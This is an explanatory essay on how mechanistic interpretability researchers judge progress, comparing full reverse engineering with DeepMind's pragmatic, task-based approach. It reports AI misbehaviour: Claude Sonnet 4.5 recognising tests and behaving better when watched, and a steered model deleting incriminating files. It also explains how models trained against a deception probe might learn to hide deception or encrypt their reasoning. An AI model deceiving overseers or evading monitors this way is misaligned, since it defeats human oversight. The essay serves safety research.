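# How mechanistic interpretability researchers choose questions and judge progress without ground truth

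## What mechanistic interpretability studies and why it has few known answers

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's weights and activations to explain how it produces its behaviour. The weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers the network computes for each input. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the aim as translating these computations into algorithms that people can understand, and they repeat the researcher Chris Olah's comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer a practical criterion, by which someone understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical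 goal such as controlling it.

AI safety motivates much of the work. Two models can give identical outputs using quite different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Behavioural tests alone may not distinguish them, but examining their internals might. For most trained networks, however, researchers have no ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer to check an explanation against, and they disagree about how to work without it.

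### From text to prediction

Most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it runs on a laptop. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position that every later component reads from and adds to.

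The additions happen layer by layer, and each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and brings over a correspondingly weighted mix of information. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time: it passes the vector through a wider bank of neurons with a nonlinear function and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

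h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream once the heads of that layer have made their additions. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to sum to one gives the probabilities.

The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls this additive view central because it lets researchers ask what a single component contributed. The contributions are still not independent, since what each component adds depends on what earlier ones added.

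Early researchers hoped that each neuron would respond to one thing, but they found that many respond to several unrelated things. Attention has since shifted to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many activations. According to a popular hypothesis, superposition, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour. Researchers have to propose circuits because nothing in the network marks where one ends and another begins.

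### Mary, John and the drink

One small task recurs throughout the literature, which is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". A competent reader continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. In each sentence, the opening clause names two people, one of them then gives something to the other, and the right answer is the recipient's name.

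Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was 49%, with the rest going to other continuations. Wang and colleagues also proposed a circuit for the task, and later researchers have built on it.

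The task suits the field because the right answer is a single token and the sentences are easy to vary. It also shows how little outputs alone reveal about how a model chooses its answer. "Choose the name that has occurred only once" and "choose the person who is not doing the giving" pick the same name in all of these sentences. A researcher could write new sentences for which the two rules give different names, but more than one rule would still fit the model's answers.

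### The basic tools

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Probes and sparse autoencoders, by themselves, observe.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. For the Mary and John sentences, one could record the residual stream at the last token and train a probe to tell which name came up twice. A flexible enough probe may score well by memorising quirks of the data. To control for this, researchers use a standard check, due to Hewitt and Liang, in which they train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's.

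Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without first choosing a property to look for. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions, called features, and z records how strongly each is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many non-zero entries in z, so that only a few features are active at a time. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, but these labels are interpretations and can be wrong.

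In ablation, the bluntest intervention, researchers replace a component's activation and observe how the output changes. Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and later components may rely on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used average activations instead. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which keeps the information about sentence structure and removes the information about which name is repeated. A component may still matter if ablating it has little effect, because later components can partly compensate for the loss.

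Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher might take an activation from a run on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John, and copy it into a run on a prompt with a different answer. The activation's effect is measured by how far the prediction shifts towards John. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change the model's behaviour. They often compute it by taking the average activation over examples of one behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of another. Steering can work very well and still provide little evidence about mechanism, since the added vector may change the output through a route the model does not ordinarily use.

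### Why the answers are missing

Developers design the training procedure, and training sets the weights. According to Sharkey and colleagues, developers do not need to understand the mechanisms a model has learned, and in almost all cases they do not. Someone reverse engineering a compiled program could in principle compare their reconstruction with the source code that somebody wrote, but a network has no such original.

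Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a model, whereas neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain, and they can repeat an intervention as often as they like. They can measure exactly how far the logit difference falls when they ablate a given head in a given way. But they cannot look up whether "this head detects repeated names" is the right description of the head.

Intuition about how a network should perform a task is a poor substitute for ground truth. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, which learned a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. Researchers can test interpretability methods on models built with a known mechanism, but this doesn't show how well the methods work on ordinary networks. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether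 mechanistic explanations "admit objective ground truth" at all.

So an explanation can fit the data, sound right and be false. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report an example from their own work in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 indirect-object prompts and compared SAE features between successes and failures. They counted a success only when the model's own continuation was the correct name, which is stricter than comparing two names, and the model succeeded 79.7% of the time. One of the 24,576 features, with the published label "cryptographic keys", had an average activation about 56 times higher on failures. It was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255.

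Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested the obvious explanation, that the word "keys" activates a cryptography feature, which disrupts the handling of names. They removed the feature's contribution from the residual stream, which should have restored accuracy on the keys prompts if the feature had been causing the failures. Accuracy instead went from three correct out of 45 to two. When they regenerated the prompts with five random seeds, the keys prompts still failed 75% to 93% of the time, but the feature ranked first in only one of the five runs.

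The behavioural finding is solid, but the mechanism behind it is unknown. The cause might lie in several features together or in an earlier layer. The ablation covered only one feature at one layer, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Experiments in this field commonly rule out one explanation without establishing another.

### Four claims of rising strength

Many disputes over results arise because someone proves one claim but asserts another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of neuroscience to separate the steps of inference. Adapted to the running example, these steps give four distinct claims.

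The weakest claim is that information is present. A probe is enough to show that the residual stream at the last token of the Mary and John sentence contains the identity of the repeated name, provided the probe works on new sentences and beats its random-label control. This doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Hu and colleagues note that in human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against moving from evidence of this kind to claims about control, which treats an association as though it were the effect of an intervention.

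The second claim is that the network uses the information. To test this, the researcher has to change the information and see how the prediction responds. If the claim is true, patching in the activation from the sentence where Mary does the giving should move the answer towards John. The test also needs a control, in which patching in an activation from a different sentence where John is again the giver should change little. Without the control, the first result might only show that disturbing the network at this point changes the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) generalizes this requirement to controls tied to the identity of the variable under test, and summarizes the gaps between kinds of evidence as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used".

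The next kind of claim is that a component plays a particular role. A drop in performance after ablation can't establish the role by itself, because many roles would produce the same drop. Suppose ablating an attention head ruins the prediction of "Mary". The head might detect repetition, copy names to the output, or supply something that any fluent sentence needs. To support one of these accounts, researchers need experiments for which the accounts predict different results. If the head detects repetition, it should respond when the second "John" becomes "Peter" but not when "store" becomes "park". If it copies names, it should still do so in sentences where no name repeats.

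*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that three respectable kinds of evidence can agree on a component's role without proving it. Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five selected heads damaged this task about four times as much as any other. Probes could read task information from the heads, and restoring the leading head's normal activation across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggested that the head signals which operation to perform. But when Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, while an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying general context, or at least nothing specific to addition. The full version of this test covered only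 about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, so it does not show that attention heads never carry an operation.

The strongest claim is that the whole mechanism is known. For the Mary and John sentence, supporting this claim would require a list of the parts, including MLPs as well as attention heads, the role of each, how each depends on the others, and reasons to think nothing important is missing. The account should also predict what happens on sentences nobody used to build it. A complete account of how GPT-2 small continues these sentences would also have to explain why an ordinary noun like "the keys" so often makes the model fail. Researchers have devised formal tests of how much of a behaviour a proposed circuit captures, but a high score on such a test isn't enough to show that the whole mechanism is known.

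How strong a claim a researcher needs depends on its purpose. Someone who wants an alarm for when a model is about to deceive its user may need only the first claim, if the signal is reliable. Someone who wants assurance that a model has no hidden way of deceiving needs something close to the fourth. According to Barez and colleagues, research priorities have split along roughly these lines, with some groups working on monitoring and steering without complete understanding and others pursuing a full causal account even if it takes a great deal of resources. Every researcher therefore has to decide which question to ask of a network and what result would count as progress, without known answers to check either decision against.

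## The case for full reverse engineering

Some researchers want the field to aim for a complete account of how a network computes its outputs. They accept that this is a long way off for large models, but argue that partial methods mislead people too easily and that only a full account would support certain conclusions about safety.

### Olah's programme

The programme began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that single neurons, and even single weights, were worth thousands of hours of study, much as cells were to early microscopists. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can rigorously understand, and similar features and circuits form in different models. The third claim, universality, matters because researchers would have to start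 again with each model if every model had its own circuits.

Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that appeared to detect curves, each at its own angle. They generated images that excited these neurons, collected photographs that did the same, and drew artificial curves. When they rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They also worked out a curve-detecting algorithm from the weights. When they set new weights by hand to implement it, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This last test is hard to pass by accident because the explanation must be detailed enough to set the weights from. They left many smaller weights unexplained.

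Neurons with several meanings were the main obstacle to full reverse engineering. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" such networks into cleaner ones or to train networks that did not mix meanings.

Olah (2023) argues in *Interpretability Dreams* for starting with small parts, even though the questions people care about concern whole models, because it is easy to find false support for a plausible idea. For example, someone who expects an image model to contain a dog-head detector can train a probe that seems to find one in a layer that has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, since those together predict a dog's head very well. Olah wanted circuits to serve as a foundation, like axioms, which mathematicians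 rarely work from but can use to check a claim.

The safety goal was to support statements such as "a model will never lie". Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Olah suggested that researchers with a complete list of a model's features might be able to go through them one by one and draw conclusions about all of its behaviour, though he called this idea vague and highly speculative. Anthropic, the AI company where Olah works, has a more modest target. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

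### Gao's debugger

By late 2025 some leading researchers had given up on the full goal. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had come to think that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described his team's move to work it could judge by objective tasks. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied in December with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

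Gao's first argument compares two ways of finding a fault in software. A programmer can add print statements, which display a few chosen values while the program runs. Each run yields a little information, which can add up to a misleading picture. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect its state, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way when a model's outputs fit more than one hypothesis, for example when the model may be scheming (hiding its real aims while appearing to cooperate). Current tools fall short of a debugger, because researchers can read every number in a network but have no tool that attaches a meaningful name to each value.

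The second argument is that understanding carries over to later systems. Highly capable future AI will probably look very different from current models, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to it. A programmer who switches settings until a program works has no idea when the fix will fail, and researchers who don't know why an alignment method works are similarly less likely to know which changes would break it.

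This kind of transfer has precedents. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts gives the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Their discovery in transformers helped researchers design better state space models, which have a different architecture. However, this transfer improved capabilities and did not involve predicting when a safety method would fail.

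### Tests that every method fails

Gao argues that researchers can tell whether they are getting closer to full understanding, even though nobody has a watertight definition of it. AI developers have no agreed definition of general intelligence either, and they have progressed very fast by improving scores on imperfect tests. Gao proposes two kinds of measure.

One way to judge feature quality starts with a researcher writing an explanation of when a feature is active. A person or model then uses only that explanation to predict the feature's activation at each token, and the researcher runs the network with the predicted values in place of the real ones. If the network's performance does not suffer, the explanation has captured what mattered about the feature. A label like "cryptographic keys" could look convincing beside a few example texts and still fail this test.

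The other is circuit faithfulness, or whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao's preferred test is causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers have devised. Researchers therefore use weaker measures, and progress means passing increasingly strong tests. The zero scores show that the field is far from saturating its measures, but a test that every technique fails can't rank two techniques or show which change helped. Researchers rely on the weaker tests for that, so Gao's claim of good feedback depends on how sound those tests are.

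Gao also thinks researchers have too little incentive to be rigorous. A paper that explains a circuit to a higher standard may look no more impressive than earlier circuit papers, so few people want to write one. Gao wants the field to value rigour more. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) describes a similar problem for pragmatic interpretability. If people judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods at a task, only work that does so survives, whether or not it produced understanding.

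### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao's main evidence of progress is an OpenAI project that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They took the second route that Olah and colleagues had suggested, training networks to be less tangled from the start.

They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The networks started dense, and the share of weights allowed to be nonzero shrank over roughly the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels (individual numbers) of the residual stream, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

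Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations. One task requires the model to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while every other node was frozen at its average activation over the pretraining data. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.

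This ablation is harsher than Wang and colleagues', which averaged over sentences with the same grammar. Averaging over all kinds of code removes most of the structural information that their average kept, so the circuit has to do more of the computation itself.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well overall, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Its circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. In an essay, Gao contrasts such circuits with one proposed by Wang and colleagues, which has more than two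 dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and leaves out the MLPs. Gao concedes that the comparison is awkward because Wang and colleagues were explaining a model that already existed.

A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, offers better support for the debugger argument because it led to predictions about failures. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth, and a later head turns that measure into a yes-or-no answer. If this is right, unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it with only one. Both errors occurred in the full, unpruned model. Dilution also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the problem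 was not specific to sparse training.

Among models of a given size, those with more weights set to zero had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Increasing model size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and use. They think part of that gap is permanent because chips handle solid blocks of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones.

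Gao and colleagues also analyzed only three tasks by hand, which they chose because the tasks seemed simple. Each took them about a day's work. They report that their circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

### Small circuits that mislead

The first close check came in February 2026, in Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result that sparse models tended to have smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether the circuits matched what the models were doing.

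One test used the nonsense task of continuing "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". No sensible model of English does this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. So the search can assemble a mechanism from parts that the network never used in that way. In other circuits, nodes had different meanings in the pruned model and the original.

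Another test had a problem of rival rules like the one in the Mary and John task. Drori used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can get the answer from either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second. The full model was right on 89% of such prompts and on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the target for accuracy. Many of those circuits used the second rule and failed almost completely on the same-gender prompts.

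These results concern the search for circuits and leave open whether sparse training is a good idea. Drori had also replaced activations with zero instead of an average, because that produced smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, though, even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Drori improved the score for size and accuracy but may have made the explanations worse, which is the danger of optimizing for a weak measure.

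In a second follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked beyond the chosen tasks. They sampled individual nonzero weights and asked whether a short rule could describe when each one matters. They deleted a weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write candidate rules. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than a quarter. The rule also had to work on text that the language model had not seen.

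| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense counterpart of the story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. But even in the best case, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight contributes. In the essay, Gao had already conceded that randomly chosen neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

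### Too much detail for one person

A commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether the goal makes sense. If full understanding means that some person can answer any question about a model, the commenter argued, it is unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no one can hold all of it in mind. Looking up the relevant part of the network for each question would not make the person certain of the answer, because they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again requires all the detail. If they settled for good but inconclusive arguments, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious.

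Olah's answer to the problem of scale is that features are organised. The curve detectors form a family, so one description with angle as a variable covers them all. Some language models have neurons for a particular token in a particular language, which suggests a family with two variables. People can understand a large database without reading each entry, and Olah hopes the same will be true of networks. Most of the evidence comes from image models, and Olah expects similar structure in language models once researchers can undo superposition. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) adds that biologists have understood very complex systems with much poorer access than researchers have to networks, though Goodfire builds interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in optimism.

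This is a reasonable answer to the worry about volume. It helps less with certainty, because a description that fits almost every member of a family still allows exceptions, and a claim that a model will never lie requires ruling them out. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a related difficulty in a comment on Gao's announcement of the sparse models. He said that the circuits behind a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect to need AI help with circuits of that size, and they concede that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Olah was wary of relying on AI for this because people would then have to trust one model to audit another.

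### Self-repair

The same commenter had also grown less optimistic about inconclusive arguments, because processes inside networks interfere with causal tests. One is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation and can hide its effect. Another is the action of negative heads, which lower the score of the model's top answer.

Work on sparse models partly addresses the concern about self-repair. Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside a circuit, including any backup there, and the circuit still did its task. When they ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed, so nothing else could take over. Self-repair therefore does not seem to have hidden much on these simple tasks.

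However, ablating many nodes together creates a different problem. A commenter on Drori's post explained that a search can select important nodes whose removals happen to cancel, and so reach almost any result with a small circuit. The commenter suggested letting an opponent choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to ablate, to find the most damaging combination. A circuit that survives this test is much less likely to depend on such cancellation. The opponent needs limits, such as having to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it can exploit noise to break even a correct circuit.

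### Models that nobody uses

Gao and colleagues think developers are unlikely ever to train sparse frontier models because doing so takes too much compute. This leaves open what a sparse model can reveal about the dense models that people use.

One reply relies on universality: if sparse and dense models share recurring patterns, researchers could learn those patterns in sparse models, where they are easiest to see. Gao's essay sets an intermediate goal of an interpretable GPT-1, a model that people understand throughout and that is as capable as OpenAI's first GPT from 2018. Studying it would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. The bracket failure appeared in both sparse and dense models, which is encouraging evidence of shared patterns, but it is only one case.

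Another reply is to connect sparse and dense models directly. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent that change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task. Both models had only four layers, and successful steering is weak evidence that two models compute something in the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the resources needed by building a bridged model for one important area, such as deception or refusals.

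Researchers are also trying to find sparse structure inside existing models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) factorises the weights of a trained dense model into sparse parts, without training a separate sparse model. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026 hope to identify and remove "interference weights", which are connections that arise only because features share a crowded space and that don't help the model. If they succeed, the remaining weights should reflect the model's real circuits. These methods would answer the objection more fully than bridges, because they start from the model that people want explained.

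### Detectors and concealment

Another commenter on Gao's essay made an argument for ambitious work that does not depend on any of these results. Many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. Suppose developers have a probe that detects deception, and they train a model until the probe no longer detects any. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the probe misses. Training rewards both outcomes equally, so the more developers train against the probe, the less reliable its negative results become. A third commenter thought this argument understated the problem, because a capable model might in effect encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to detect.

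The value of a less ambitious tool therefore depends on how developers use it as well as on its accuracy. The first of these two commenters noted that trying different training methods and keeping those that improve the signal creates less pressure to conceal than training on the signal directly. A probe that developers hold back for checking finished models should stay reliable even longer. Less ambitious tools can still be useful, and the commenter thought highly of them.

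Deeper understanding might raise the limit in two ways. Developers who know why a model deceives could correct the cause, whereas a probe would only let them penalise the deception it detects. An account of the whole mechanism may also be harder to evade than a single signal. The second point is conjecture, and a model under enough pressure might learn to evade circuit-level tools too.

The commenter would call a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. In his essay, Amodei estimated that interpretability would take five to ten years to become a reliable way of diagnosing advanced models, and warned that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On that schedule, the ambitious programme would probably finish in time only if AI did much of the work, and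 researchers would then face Olah's question of how far to trust the AI.

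## The case for testing research on useful tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why Neel Nanda and colleagues abandoned full reverse engineering. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour they now cared about most, such as long chains of reasoning by AI agents in complicated environments. Models had also become more interesting to study. Before 2025, for example, researchers had hardly ever seen a model behave differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

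The Google DeepMind team now picks problems that bear on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, turns out well. It judges its work by objective tasks on today's models. The team does not want every researcher to follow, but it claims that the next one to choose a project will probably do more good this way. It thinks reverse engineering should be one approach among several, but would judge it by the same standard. This directly contradicts Gao, who counts a better score on a test of circuit faithfulness as progress, because the team would ask what the better circuit made possible.

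### From goal to proxy task

A focused project starts from a theory of change, an account of how the work could help. For example, developers will have to test future models to find out whether they are safe, and the results will be misleading if the models detect the tests and behave better than usual. From this the researchers derive what the team calls a North Star, a goal that would be a real step forward. In this example, the goal is to stop models from acting differently under test. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers then choose a proxy task, an objective task on a current model that tracks progress towards the North Star. The proxy task might be to take a model that behaves well because it has detected a test, and suppress that effect.

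Google DeepMind suggests that researchers ask whether success at a task would change their minds about how close they are to the North Star, and pick another task if it would not. The team's own work on sparse autoencoders in early 2024 failed this check, because nobody could say what a lower but still nonzero reconstruction error would let them do.

A proxy task can be as simple as testing one prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, then ablating that direction should make the model comply, and anyone can check whether it does. The team wants results that make sense outside interpretability. It would trust a finding that a steering vector makes a model blackmail people more often over a finding that an SAE feature has causal effects and seems, from its example texts, to represent evaluation awareness.

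Once they have a task, researchers should try the simplest methods first, a rule the team calls method minimalism. These methods include changing the prompt, reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), steering, probes and the prefill attack, which forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. Complicated methods have more settings and places for bugs, and engineers are less likely to use them in a product. Researchers should develop a new method only after the standard ones have failed. They should then find out why the standard methods failed and compare the new method with them.

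In one project the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang started with a task and then looked for a method that worked. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. They wanted to train a model on data in which every example had such a cue, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed, including removing unwanted concepts from the training gradients. They eventually succeeded by ablating the parts of activation space that corresponded to those concepts.

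The team concedes that much of this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. Some of it uses a model's internals without explaining anything, and some explains behaviour without looking inside the model. The team argues that the label matters less than whether people trained in the field have skills the problem requires.

### What the argument rests on

The Google DeepMind team lists two premises for its approach: that the researcher's main priority is for AGI to go well, and that the work should produce benefits within about ten years. The team thinks either premise is enough to motivate part of the approach. Researchers who only want to understand networks can ignore theories of change, but the team thinks they should still check their ideas against objective tasks. Even if AGI is 20 years away, the team expects research with regular feedback to progress faster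 than a long-term project without it. The team gives extra weight to work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years, so a reader who is confident that it will arrive much later should feel less urgency.

The answer to Gao also depends on a belief that the team states in a footnote and says was not decisive for the pivot. The team thinks networks contain some legible structure that shows the main factors behind a behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the legible structure, and the team is content to leave the tail unexplained or try to limit its effects. This is a reasonable bet for explaining why a model did something odd, but a worse one for ruling out hidden deception.

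### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is an audit that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic ran before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's group subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, even though the field had worked for years on SAEs, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

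Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* confirms the numbers but reports more mixed results. The 0% comes from 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit unethical actions, such as deleting evidence against the model. In over 80% of them, the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The researchers subtracted 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting any one of them made the model mention tests less often. The highest resulting rate of misaligned actions was 8–9%, but most vectors produced rates of 1–5% or 0%.

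The 8% is the largest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strengths by hand to give visible effects. It is good evidence that the original 0% was too low, but it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it never suspected a test. The effect also varied between sets of scenarios. Steering produced one or a few misaligned actions on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none on a set about financial crime. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but also saw signs that the model was "genuinely fairly aligned". Google DeepMind made a stronger claim when it remarked that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

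Side effects are a harder problem. If the vector also represents something about ethical behaviour, subtracting it would make the model behave worse even if the model's suspicion of a test had nothing to do with its good behaviour. Subtracting a large enough vector might also damage the model's reasoning in general. To check for general damage, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features of the same size as the chosen ones, and the model took no misaligned actions. This control cannot rule out that the vector mixes suspicion of a test with ethical behaviour. Anthropic thought that unlikely, because none of the prompt pairs mentioned good or bad behaviour.

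One transcript shows why the doubt remains. The steered model did its routine work and then deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, whereas unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually do reason about it. Anthropic suggested that steering might have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or might have made it reason less well. Google DeepMind says it is important to check for such side effects, though it doubts that one explains the result.

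The audit is also weaker evidence against SAEs than the team's account suggests. The researchers scaled the SAE features to a common size but not the vectors from prompt pairs, so the audit was not a controlled comparison of methods. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content was one of two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The audit does show that a method that needs very few resources was enough to get a useful result.

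Others have since tried similar steering on open models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts to compute a direction for evaluation awareness in each of six models. At the best layer, the direction separated test prompts from real conversations moderately well in all six. But a prompt's position along it barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the models a random direction predicted mentions as well or better. The models rarely mentioned tests, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. Even so, a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them.

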